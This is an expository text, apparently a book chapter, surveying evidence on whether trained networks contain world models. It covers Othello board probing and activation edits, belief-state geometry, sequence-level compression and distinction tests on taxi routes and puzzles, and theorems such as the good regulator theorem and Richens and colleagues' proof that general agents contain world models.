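The best-known test of this kind uses Othello on the full eight-by-eight board. Two players take turns placing discs. Each move flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and must flip at least one. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to continue games from a list of the squares played. The network had eight layers, with 512 activations per position in each. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

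Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. The network still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time, so it had not simply memorized games. They then fitted decoders to the network's layers to say whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear decoders were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer of the network, but decoders with one extra layer of computation of their own were wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer. These more complex decoders were wrong on about 25% of squares when fitted to an untrained network.

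A more powerful decoder might work out the board itself from a record of the moves. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 text, discusses this objection and credits a later experiment with resolving it. In that experiment, reported in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used linear decoders to identify whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. These decoders reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer, compared with 75% for black and white. The network did represent the board, but in terms of player and opponent rather than the colours that the first researchers looked for. The two descriptions contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is, but a linear function can't convert one to the other because that requires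 swapping the colours on every other move.

Decoding shows that the activations contain the board in a form that is simple to extract, but not that the network uses it. For example, half of a layer's activations might contain a perfect board while the later layers read only the other half. To test whether the network uses the board, researchers edit the activations until the decoder outputs a different one, let the network finish its computation, and check which moves it predicts. The predictions should stay the same if the later layers ignore the decoded board, but if they use it, the predicted moves should be legal on the edited board, even where they would be illegal on the real one.

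Li and colleagues made 1,000 edits that led to positions that could occur in play and 1,000 that led to positions that could not. They counted the legal moves that the network missed and the illegal ones that it included:

| Edited position | Average errors without the edit | Average errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable in legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable in legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

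The second row is especially hard for a lookup table to match, because a table of games has no entry for a position that no game can reach. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result more simply, by adding the decoder's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at every layer. This reduced the average error for flipping a disc from 2.72 to 0.10.

Even so, the network's internal board doesn't account for all of its predictions. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often got all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it got the whole board right. They suggest that simpler methods may work late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use more than one method.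 *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating the board and then deriving the legal moves, but that order fits the opening better than the endgame.

The basic result holds across several networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and reported recovering the board with up to 99% accuracy. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained single networks on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. For this variant, a decoder fitted to ordinary Othello worked almost as well for editing the network's internal board as one fitted to the variant itself, which suggests that the network uses much the same representation for both games.

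Chawla and colleagues' most direct evidence about structure comes from a version of Othello with the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. The directions that stood for a given square in the two versions initially looked unrelated, with an average similarity of about 0.03, where 1 means identical. A single rotation at each layer raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. They then fed the network games in the ordinary notation and rotated its activations partway through. At every layer but the last, this produced nearly perfect predictions in the scrambled notation. Although the activations that stand for any one square differ, the two representations therefore share a pattern of relations among squares, which is the kind of match Swoyer's account requires.

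### Representing uncertainty about a hidden state

In Othello, the moves determine the board, but in most other settings past observations leave the state of the world uncertain, so the best a predictor can do is keep track of how likely each state is. Suppose a source repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit, and you start listening at an unknown point. If you hear 0 then 1, the random bit must come next. If you hear 1 then 0, the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Either way, the next symbol has a 50% chance of being 0. But the symbol after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 25% chance of being 0 in the second. A predictor that kept only its forecast of the next symbol could not tell the two cases apart, which it would need to do one step later.

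Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for these probabilities inside transformers. Their data came from hidden Markov models, in which a source moves at random among hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. An ideal observer's belief state is a list $\eta$ of the probabilities of the hidden states. When the observer sees symbol $x$, the list changes to

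$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that a source in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In the first experiment, the source had three hidden states and three symbols. Its possible belief states form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle, with each corner standing for certainty about one hidden state. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer only to predict the next symbol, then fitted a linear map from its 64 final activations to the three probabilities. The decoded points formed the same fractal, even when they fitted the map to 20% of the sequences and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the decoded points collapsed to the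 middle of the triangle, so the linear map alone could not have produced the fractal.

This experiment can't show that the network represents more than its next prediction, because for this source the belief state and the next-symbol prediction are linear functions of each other. By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's criteria, the belief state would not be emergent. A better test uses a second source, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. Many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between true belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (0.31). The network therefore represented situations differently even when they differed only in what they implied for later symbols.

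A decoder could find these belief states only by combining the activations of all the layers. The theory predicts less for transformers than for recurrent networks, which carry a running state from one symbol to the next. If a recurrent network predicts perfectly, its state must contain all the information about the past that bears on the future. A transformer can use all the earlier symbols at each step, so Shai and colleagues treat the corresponding claim about its layers as a hypothesis. They also cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the second source perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Perfect answers therefore don't require this structure, and its appearance in trained networks is an empirical finding. They did not test whether the networks update their beliefs by anything like the formula above.

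Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, extended the experiment to six ordinary open language models not trained on such sources. They gave each model 20,000 symbols from one of 40 hidden Markov models and let it infer the pattern as it read. Linear decoders fitted to 1,000 late positions and tested on 4,000 others recovered the belief states with best $R^2$ values between 0.83 and 0.99, while decoders for shuffled or random beliefs failed.

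They also edited the part of the activations that the decoder used. Predictions stayed about as good as normal when the edit kept the appropriate belief, but became much worse when it substituted an unrelated one. The second result is the main evidence that the models used that part of the activations, since the first could also occur if they ignored it.

These models fall short of ideal observers, however. On four representative sources, one model's output was about as accurate as that of a predictor that uses only the last 4 to 11 symbols. Balcells and colleagues found that the model's activations usually contained better predictions than its output. Their decoders also recovered the beliefs appropriate to other, related sources better than would be possible from the true beliefs alone, so some of what they picked up was not specific to the actual source.

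Ordinary text is a harder case because nobody knows its hidden states in advance, so there is no correct belief to fit a decoder to. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents, and found 13 promising groups of features. But features can fill out such a shape even if a point's position in it predicts nothing more than the individual features do. On examples near the corners, where one hidden state would be almost certain, position had a clear predictive advantage in only 3 of the 13 groups. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

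## Testing learned sequence models beyond single predictions

Decoding experiments require access to a network's activations. Other tests use only its predictions but check them over whole sequences of events, because a network can predict almost every next event correctly and still fail to track the process that produces them.

These tests are easiest to define for a deterministic finite automaton, a system with finitely many states and a fixed rule for how each event changes the state. Suppose a bus card holds at most two rides and starts full. Each trip uses one ride, and an empty card can't be used for a trip. A top-up is always allowed and restores the card to two rides.

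| Rides left | Some histories that lead there | Is "ride" allowed next? | Is "ride, ride" allowed next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | nothing yet; top-up; ride, top-up | yes | yes |
| 1 | ride; top-up, ride | yes | no |
| 0 | ride, ride | no | no |

Two histories that lead to the same state must allow the same continuations, because the card behaves identically from then on. If they lead to different states, at least one continuation must be possible after one history but not the other, or we could merge the states without changing which sequences are possible. For example, a card with two rides left and a card with one allow the same next events, but only the first allows two rides in a row.

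The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, generalizes this. Two histories belong to the same group if they allow exactly the same continuations. A finite automaton can describe the allowed sequences only if there are finitely many groups, and the smallest such automaton has one state for each group. The card has three groups, plus a fourth for sequences that have already broken the rules. The ε-transducer is produced by the same merging, but with probabilities instead of "allowed or not".

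A predictor that always suggests "top-up" is legal after every history, yet it contains no information about the card. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a larger example based on Connect 4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a predictor that picks columns at random suggests a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because few positions have a full column.

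A predictor that always allows exactly the legal moves also allows exactly the legal sequences, because a sequence is legal when every move in it is legal. But a nearly perfect predictor may confuse states whose differences appear many moves later.

### Scores for compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues therefore devised two tests, which count a model as allowing a move if it gives the move a probability above 1%.

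The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state. The researchers sample 30 continuations that the model allows after the first history and check whether the model also allows them after the second. The pair scores 0 if there is any mismatch and 1 otherwise. Since 30 samples can miss a mismatch, the average score over many pairs is, if anything, too high.

The distinction test takes histories that lead to different states. Let $B$ be the set of shortest sequences that are allowed from the first state but not from the second, where "shortest" means that no earlier part of the sequence already separates the two. For a card with two rides left and a card with one, $B$ contains only "ride, ride". Let $B_m$ be the corresponding set according to the model. Let $D$ contain all the sequences that are really allowed only from the first state, and $D_m$ all those that the model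 allows only after the first history. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap D_m|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap D|}{|B_m|}$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the model's predictions reflect, and precision is the share of differences in the model's predictions that are real. A predictor that allows everything has perfect compression but a recall of 0, so neither test is enough alone.

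### Taxi routes through Manhattan

To try out the tests, the researchers took the start and end points of New York taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the origin and destination, then a list of compass directions. They trained one transformer on 2.9 million shortest routes, a second on 31 million routes that were shortest after they randomly changed street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on 91 million random routes. For new pairs of origins and destinations, the transformers produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the first transformer's routes were the shortest possible.

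| Training routes | Top prediction legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The figures in the first column are rounded, and no model was perfect. Linear decoders also located the taxi correctly in at least 91% of cases, so all three models looked excellent by the usual measures. The third model's compression score was 1.00 when the continuations were one move long, and fell to 0.50 only when they were longer.

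Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each model's routes implied. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and used real streets whenever it could. When a route included an illegal turn, the algorithm added the new street that allowed the largest number of the moves that followed. The map for the third model had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. As a control, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan than the model's map did, so occasional random errors did not explain the model's map.

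They then forced the models to take detours by replacing some of their moves with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. These are the fractions of valid routes:

| Chance of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest with traffic | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

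A driver who followed the first model would get unreliable directions after very few road closures. The third model is harder to judge, because it failed the compression test for half of the states but still worked when detours replaced half of its moves.

### Othello games and seating puzzles

The Othello network previously examined with decoders, which was trained on random legal games, did well on the new tests. It scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall, and at least 96% of its games stayed legal whatever the rate of detours. A network of the same kind trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27, and 5% of its games stayed legal with random detours at 10% of moves. Training on next moves can therefore lead a network to track the process almost perfectly, but the result depends heavily on which games or routes it is trained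 on.

The championship network's low scores partly reflect how the tests define success. The tests count a move as forbidden if the network gives it a probability below 1%. Good players avoid most terrible moves, so an accurate model of championship play should often give a terrible but legal move a probability that low. But this can't explain the illegal moves after detours.

Vafa and colleagues also gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements that the clues so far leave possible. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement, but scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. The largest version of Qwen 1.5 had the best compression score, 0.53, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 40%.

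These compression scores understate how often the model's verdicts agreed. A pair of histories failed if the verdicts differed on any of five possible next clues. If a model judged each clue correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, its verdicts after the two histories would agree on 82% of clues, and it would pass only $0.82^5$, or 37%, of pairs. By the same calculation, a score of 0.21 corresponds to agreement on about 73% of clues. GPT-4's judgements were unreliable, but the score alone doesn't show that it lacked a consistent picture of the seating.

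### Planetary orbits and new tasks

Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would go, and Isaac Newton's laws also gave the forces on them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained on orbits would also progress from predicting positions to learning the forces. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions in new ones with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

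The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system. Its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on forces from about 9,000 simulated systems. To find the law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Newton's law is $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, all wrong. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. When the researchers replaced the network with a simple predictor given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law all five times.

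A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit around a much heavier sun, so a perfect predictor of orbits could leave the mass out even though the force depends on it, just as a perfect tic-tac-toe predictor can leave out who won. But leaving out mass can't account for all the failures. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest on each planet was 1, which removes the effect of its mass. In the search for formulas, they supplied two true forces from each test system, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and its predictions implied a force that fell exponentially with distance.

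A more general version of the test measures a model's inductive bias, its tendency to generalize in one way over another from limited data. The researchers give each state a random label of 0 or 1, train the model on 100 labelled examples, and look at the labels it predicts for other histories. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels. If $\hat{m}_D(x)$ is the prediction for history $x$ after training on data $D$, and $\phi(x)$ is the true state, the two scores are

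$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

which they rescale so that 0 means chance and 1 is perfect. The first is high when histories with the same state get the same label, and the second when histories with different states often get different ones. For a token that moves along a line of five positions, a transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, while an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, a transformer whose top choice was legal 99.9% of the time scored 0.70 and 0.62. An untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning Othello had made the network worse at telling boards apart on new tasks.

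A likely explanation for the Othello result is that next-move training favours the parts of the board that affect the next move. Networks were more likely to give two different boards the same label if the boards had the same legal moves. Networks trained to output the whole board often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves.

Othello training still helped with some new tasks. After further training to predict which player had more discs, the Othello-trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch. This also makes the earlier result easier to reconcile with the decoding experiments, since a network can represent the board even if it learns to use something else when trained on a few arbitrary labels.

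### A correct map behind incorrect routes

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) replied to the taxi results in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They examined the activations of the taxi model trained on random routes and concluded that it does have an accurate map. Their decoders identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the activations to move the taxi's represented position to another intersection, the model's next move was right for the new position in 93% of 200 cases. The figure was 8% when they inserted a random intersection and zero without the edit.

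Beckmann and colleagues attribute the bad routes to the model losing track of the taxi's position. The model stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activation. On a long trip, while the taxi is still far from its destination, the pattern for its true position weakens and a wrong one can dominate. Such trips were rare in training. Training routes typically began 9 moves from the destination, while the routes used to reconstruct the map typically covered 32 moves.

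Beckmann and colleagues also checked 146 pairs of histories from the compression test. The decoder put both histories at the correct intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. When the researchers kept the histories fixed and moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. A low score for this model therefore mostly reflects the difficulty of the remaining trip, and is poor evidence that the model places the two histories at different intersections.

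Their reply explains the errors but does not make the routes safer. Continually strengthening the correct position raised compression only from 0.52 to 0.69, and it required the researchers to already know where the taxi was. The reply also does not apply to all of the taxi models. In the one trained on shortest routes, the same decoding method reached 90% accuracy for only 12.7% of intersections.

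Better training also helps. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained transformers on the random routes for six passes through the data instead of one. They also trained one network to predict its own next internal state from its current state and the next move. They prove that if a network predicts both its next state and the next move perfectly, its internal state must contain everything from the past that bears on the future. The extra training raised compression from 0.65 to 0.71, and the share of valid routes with detours from 85% to 95%. Their test routes differed from those used in 2024, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

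### Whether the tests ask too much

A passenger wants a route that works, and doesn't care whether the model would allow the same thirty continuations after some other route to the same corner. Teoh and colleagues' results give this objection some support. Another of their networks, trained to predict several moves ahead, scored only 0.32 on compression, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary transformer. Yet it produced valid routes with detours 87% of the time, slightly more often than the transformer did. Compression is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a model handles detours.

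Even grouping states by their legal moves can be useful. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model represents intersections with the same legal turns in similar ways. If the model confuses two such intersections, its next turn is still likely to be legal, and it can often recover its position from the record of earlier turns. This grouping would count as a fault in the tests of inductive bias.

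How much to demand of a model depends on what people want it for. A researcher quoted in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* wants systems that could "adapt to any possible task", which suits someone who hopes to learn physics from a network. For giving directions, the detour test is more relevant. It also shows that the objection has limits, since the model trained on shortest routes failed 31% of the time when detours occurred at just 1% of moves.

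### Current language models and long histories

The puzzle scores date from 2024, and the few language models that Vafa and colleagues tested on orbits are from 2025. They gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the coordinates of planets and ten force values per system, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the remaining force values were poor.

The closest evidence about newer models comes from tests of whether they can work out the current state from a long record of changes. *When Context Changes* (2026) used logs in which only some operations take effect. For example, operations in a test environment have no effect, and others take effect only if a later line confirms them. Frontier reasoning models, working without tools, failed to reconstruct the current state from the full logs. The underlying task is to combine a series of rearrangements,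 which a finite automaton can do.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a practical remedy, which is to replace the full history with a verified summary of the current state. Accuracy was 0.52 to 0.59 higher with the summary. The models could therefore use the state much better than they could track it. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the summary also shortened the prompt and removed earlier mistakes. The models tested were also not the strongest available.

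*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) defines a model as "sound" if the move it outputs is legal after every legal history that has a legal next move. It describes a search for histories that break this condition. Such a search may find a rare failure that an average can hide. But the condition concerns only the move the model outputs, so the predictor that always suggests "top-up" is sound.

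### How the tests compare with weak and strong inference

Checking whether a model's top prediction is legal resembles weak inference in that each case needs only one correct answer, which may be a stock answer. The check is stricter in one way, because the examiner supplies the history, whereas weak inference lets the user look for a setup that makes the stock answer true. It is also more lenient, because the examiner checks only the move the model ranks highest.

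Full recovery of an automaton is closer to strong inference with the question fixed. If the input is the history and the question is whether a certain continuation is allowed, the model has to be right for every pair of history and continuation. (As with the simple thermostat, someone has to read a rejection as a yes to "is it forbidden?".) The compression and distinction scores only estimate this from samples. Compression also compares the model's answers with each other instead of with the truth, so a model that always allowed three rides on a full card could pass.

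The resemblance is weaker if the input is the state instead of the history. Suppose a program counts rides correctly until the first top-up and allows everything afterwards. The histories "nothing yet", "ride" and "ride, ride" reach all three states of the card, and after each of them the program correctly answers whether one ride is allowed and whether two are. Strong inference needs only one suitable setup for each input and question, so the program strongly infers how many rides in a row each state allows. But after "top-up, ride" it wrongly allows two more rides, although the card is in the same state as after "ride". The compression test can detect this error because it compares different routes to the same state. Even a perfect score on the test would not satisfy Li and colleagues, since a complete lookup table could also achieve it.

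Inductive bias has no counterpart in Wolpert's theory. His devices have fixed setups and conclusions, whereas training a network on new labels changes how it answers and so produces a different device each time. The inductive bias scores measure how the original network responds to training, and a network could score badly even if all its predictions before that training were correct.

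## Proofs that capable agents contain a model of their environment

Experiments on Othello, taxi routes and orbits examine one trained network at a time, so their results may not hold for other networks. Several researchers have tried to prove that any agent that acts well enough in its environment must contain a model of it, however the agent works inside. In these proofs, the evidence for a model is the pattern of actions the agent chooses, rather than predictions or activations.

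### The good regulator theorem

The oldest such proof comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Designers of regulators, such as systems for controlling air traffic, often build a model of what they want to control. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to show that this is necessary. They concluded that a brain, so far as it succeeds as a regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

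In their set-up, a system is in some state $S$, a regulator takes an action $R$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z$. The regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log p(z)$$

Entropy is 0 when the same outcome always occurs, and it grows as the outcomes become more varied. The theorem is that the action of the simplest optimal regulator is a function of the system's state, $R = h(S)$.

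To prove it, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes. Then the regulator isn't optimal, because it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always taking the action that leads to the more common one. An optimal regulator can therefore randomize only between actions that have the same outcome. Keeping just one of those actions in each state makes the regulator simpler without changing the outcomes.

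Conant and Ashby call the function $h$ a model, but it can be a very poor one. Suppose a wedge holds a door open, where the system is the wind and the outcome is the door's position. The door never moves, so the outcome's entropy is 0. The wedge does the same thing whatever the wind does, so its action is a constant function of the wind, which makes the wedge a model of the wind by the theorem's standard. The entropy also doesn't depend on which outcome occurs, so a heater that kept a greenhouse at a steady 70°C would count as a perfect regulator, even though the heat would kill the plants.

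The word "every" in the title is also too strong. In their comments on the theorem, Conant and Ashby allow that some optimal regulators are not models, and add that these are all unnecessarily complex. They prove only that an optimal regulator never needs to randomize.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out another gap. The proof lets the regulator respond directly to the system's state, so it assumes perfect information, and a regulator that merely copied the state would count as a model of it. Wentworth's first correction gives the regulator only some data about the system. The simplest optimal regulator then acts as if it first worked out how probable each state is, given the data, and then forgot the data. But it need not actually go through those steps. (*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, from 2025, also allows chance to affect the outcome.)

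### Remembering enough for any decision

Wentworth's second correction describes conditions under which a regulator has to store something that deserves to be called a model. Suppose a gambler reads a barometer at dawn and can take away only a short note. In the evening, a bookmaker offers a bet on whether it will rain the next day. If the odds are always even, the note only has to record whether rain is more likely than not. If the odds could be anything, the note has to record the chance of rain, because for any two chances, such as 60% and 70%, there are odds at which the gambler should bet on rain in one case and against it in the other.

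If the note also has to be as short as possible, two barometer readings that imply the same chance of rain must get the same note. Each probability of rain then has exactly one note, so the note encodes that probability. In general, the regulator's memory must encode the probabilities of the system's states given the early data, and nothing else. This holds if the regulator is optimal and stores as little as possible, and if later information can give it enough different decisions to distinguish any two sets of probabilities.

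This result is much more substantial than the original, but it depends heavily on the limit on memory. A gambler with enough paper could copy down the barometer reading and do all the work in the evening. Large neural networks often have spare capacity and are rarely optimal, so the theorem doesn't show what they store. The theorem also covers only the state of the system, not how the gambler's actions would affect it.

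### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a newer theorem that requires neither perfect performance nor a small memory. If an agent is good enough at a range of goals, the effects of its actions can be worked out from its choices. A world model here is an approximation to the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, where $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the environment moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. This is more than the Othello decoders recovered, which was only the current state of the board.

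The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent always sees the current state. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The last condition excludes permanent accidents, such as breaking a machine beyond repair.

A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence is a list of simple goals that must be achieved in order, and a composite goal is achieved by completing any one of several sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

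An agent has failure rate $\delta$ up to depth $n$ if, for every goal of that depth or less,

$$P(\text{success}) \;\geq\; (1 - \delta) \times \text{the best possible } P(\text{success})$$

With $\delta = 0.2$, for example, the agent must succeed at least 80% as often as a perfect one would. The agent is also deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action given the same history and goal. The proof uses only a small set of the goals, so it still applies to an agent that does very badly on the others.

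### Estimating one probability from choices

Suppose a warehouse robot has to push a door that sticks, and each push opens it with probability 0.35. An observer who doesn't know this number can find it by giving the robot goals of the following kind and watching its first action. The robot starts away from the door and has two ways to succeed:

- Its first action is "push", and of its next 20 pushes at the closed door, at most $k$ open it.
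- Its first action is "wait", and of its next 20 pushes at the closed door, more than $k$ open it.

The first action has no use except to commit the robot to one option. Since the goal sets no time limit, a competent robot can always get back to the closed door for another push, so its success depends only on how often the door opens. That number follows a binomial distribution:

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ |
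|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.245 | 0.755 |
| 6 | 0.417 | 0.583 |
| 7 | 0.601 | 0.399 |
| 8 | 0.762 | 0.238 |

A perfect robot waits when $k$ is 6 or less and pushes when $k$ is 7 or more. The observer sees this switch and divides the midpoint between 6 and 7 by the number of pushes to get an estimate of $6.5/20 = 0.325$.

A robot with a failure rate of 0.2 can choose an option only if its chance of success is at least 80% of the other's. At $k = 6$ the worse option has only 71% of the better one's chance, and at $k = 7$ only 66%, so this robot has to switch at the same point as the perfect one. A failure rate of 0.5 would let it switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate could range from 0.275 to 0.375. With a failure rate of 0.9, the estimate could range from 0.175 to 0.475.

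More pushes make up for poor performance. With 2,000 pushes instead of 20, even the robot with a failure rate of 0.9 has to switch at a point that puts the estimate between about 0.34 and 0.36. If $p$ is the true probability and $\hat{p}$ the estimate, Richens and colleagues' general bound for goals of depth $n$ is

$$|\hat{p} - p| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The depth for 20 pushes is 41, because each push takes two steps in the sequence (pushing the closed door, then getting the required result) and the first action takes one. With $\delta = 0.5$, the bound on the error is 0.15, twice the largest error in the example. Quadrupling the number of pushes halves the bound. For nearly perfect agents and very deep goals, the error shrinks faster, roughly as $\delta/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$.

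Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result gives all the transition probabilities. The probabilities of rare events are the hardest to recover. If the door opened on fewer than about 3.4% of pushes, 20 pushes would more likely than not produce no openings, and a perfect robot would choose "push" for every $k$. It would make the same choices whether the chance was one in a hundred or one in a million, so it wouldn't need to distinguish between them.

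The proof depends on the robot committing itself before it has pushed the door even once. A robot that could practise on the door first could start with no idea of how often the door opens. Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent machines could do without internal ones. But the theorem counts against his view only where an agent has to decide before it can observe its environment.

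### Agents that pursue only immediate goals

The bound is of no use for goals of depth 1, and a second theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that this isn't just a weakness of the method. An agent that is perfect at every goal about the very next state only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely that action is to work. If all actions had the same effects, any choice would be perfect, whatever the probabilities. The agent's choices are therefore compatible with any value of any single transition probability.

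They conclude that no procedure can even partly determine the probabilities from an agent with immediate goals. This is slightly too strong. If the agent wants the door open at the next step and pushes rather than waits, the door must be at least as likely to be open after pushing as after waiting. That rules out a 10% chance after pushing combined with a 90% chance after waiting, though it doesn't limit either probability alone. Such an agent may therefore contain a ranking of its actions without containing the probabilities of their outcomes.

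### Recovering a model from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. Even so, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell as the agents gained experience:

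| Goal depth setting | Error after 500 steps of training | Error after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

The experiment shows that the procedure can find an agent's explicit model without looking inside the agent. It can't show that agents develop models on their own, because these agents planned with a model that the researchers had built into them. The first column of errors shows that asking about much deeper goals hardly improved the estimates for the least experienced agents, presumably because the remaining error was in the agents' own models.

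### Agents that randomize and agents that cannot see

The original proof assumes that the agent never randomizes and always sees the state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions but requires a failure rate below 1/2. This limit rules out a robot that chooses between the two options by tossing a coin. The options' chances of success add up to 1, so this robot would succeed half the time for every $k$. It would always do at least half as well as a perfect robot, but we could learn nothing about the door from its choices.

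Below that limit, the observer looks for the point where the agent switches from favouring one option to favouring the other. Cifuentes's example uses the same numbers as the door, 20 trials with a probability of 0.35, and a failure rate of 0.2. At $k = 6$, a randomizing robot can take the worse option up to 70% of the time and still meet the standard, whereas a deterministic one can't take it at all. The observer's estimate could be 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35, depending on how the robot randomizes. Randomizing agents can therefore meet the standard while knowing less, but only within a limit.

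The result for partly observed environments covers even an agent that receives the same observation in every state and so never finds out where it is. Such an agent can still do as well as possible at these goals by choosing actions at random after its first one, because it will eventually make all the required attempts by chance. Only the first action requires a decision, and the agent needs the transition probability to make it. Cifuentes notes that the agent can achieve a goal without realizing it.

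The proof depends on defining goals in terms of the true state. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that always saw the same thing could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the transitions. A penalty for taking a long time might also break the proof, because wandering at random would no longer be good enough. The theorem's goals therefore test how well an agent compares probabilities, but hardly test its ability to navigate.

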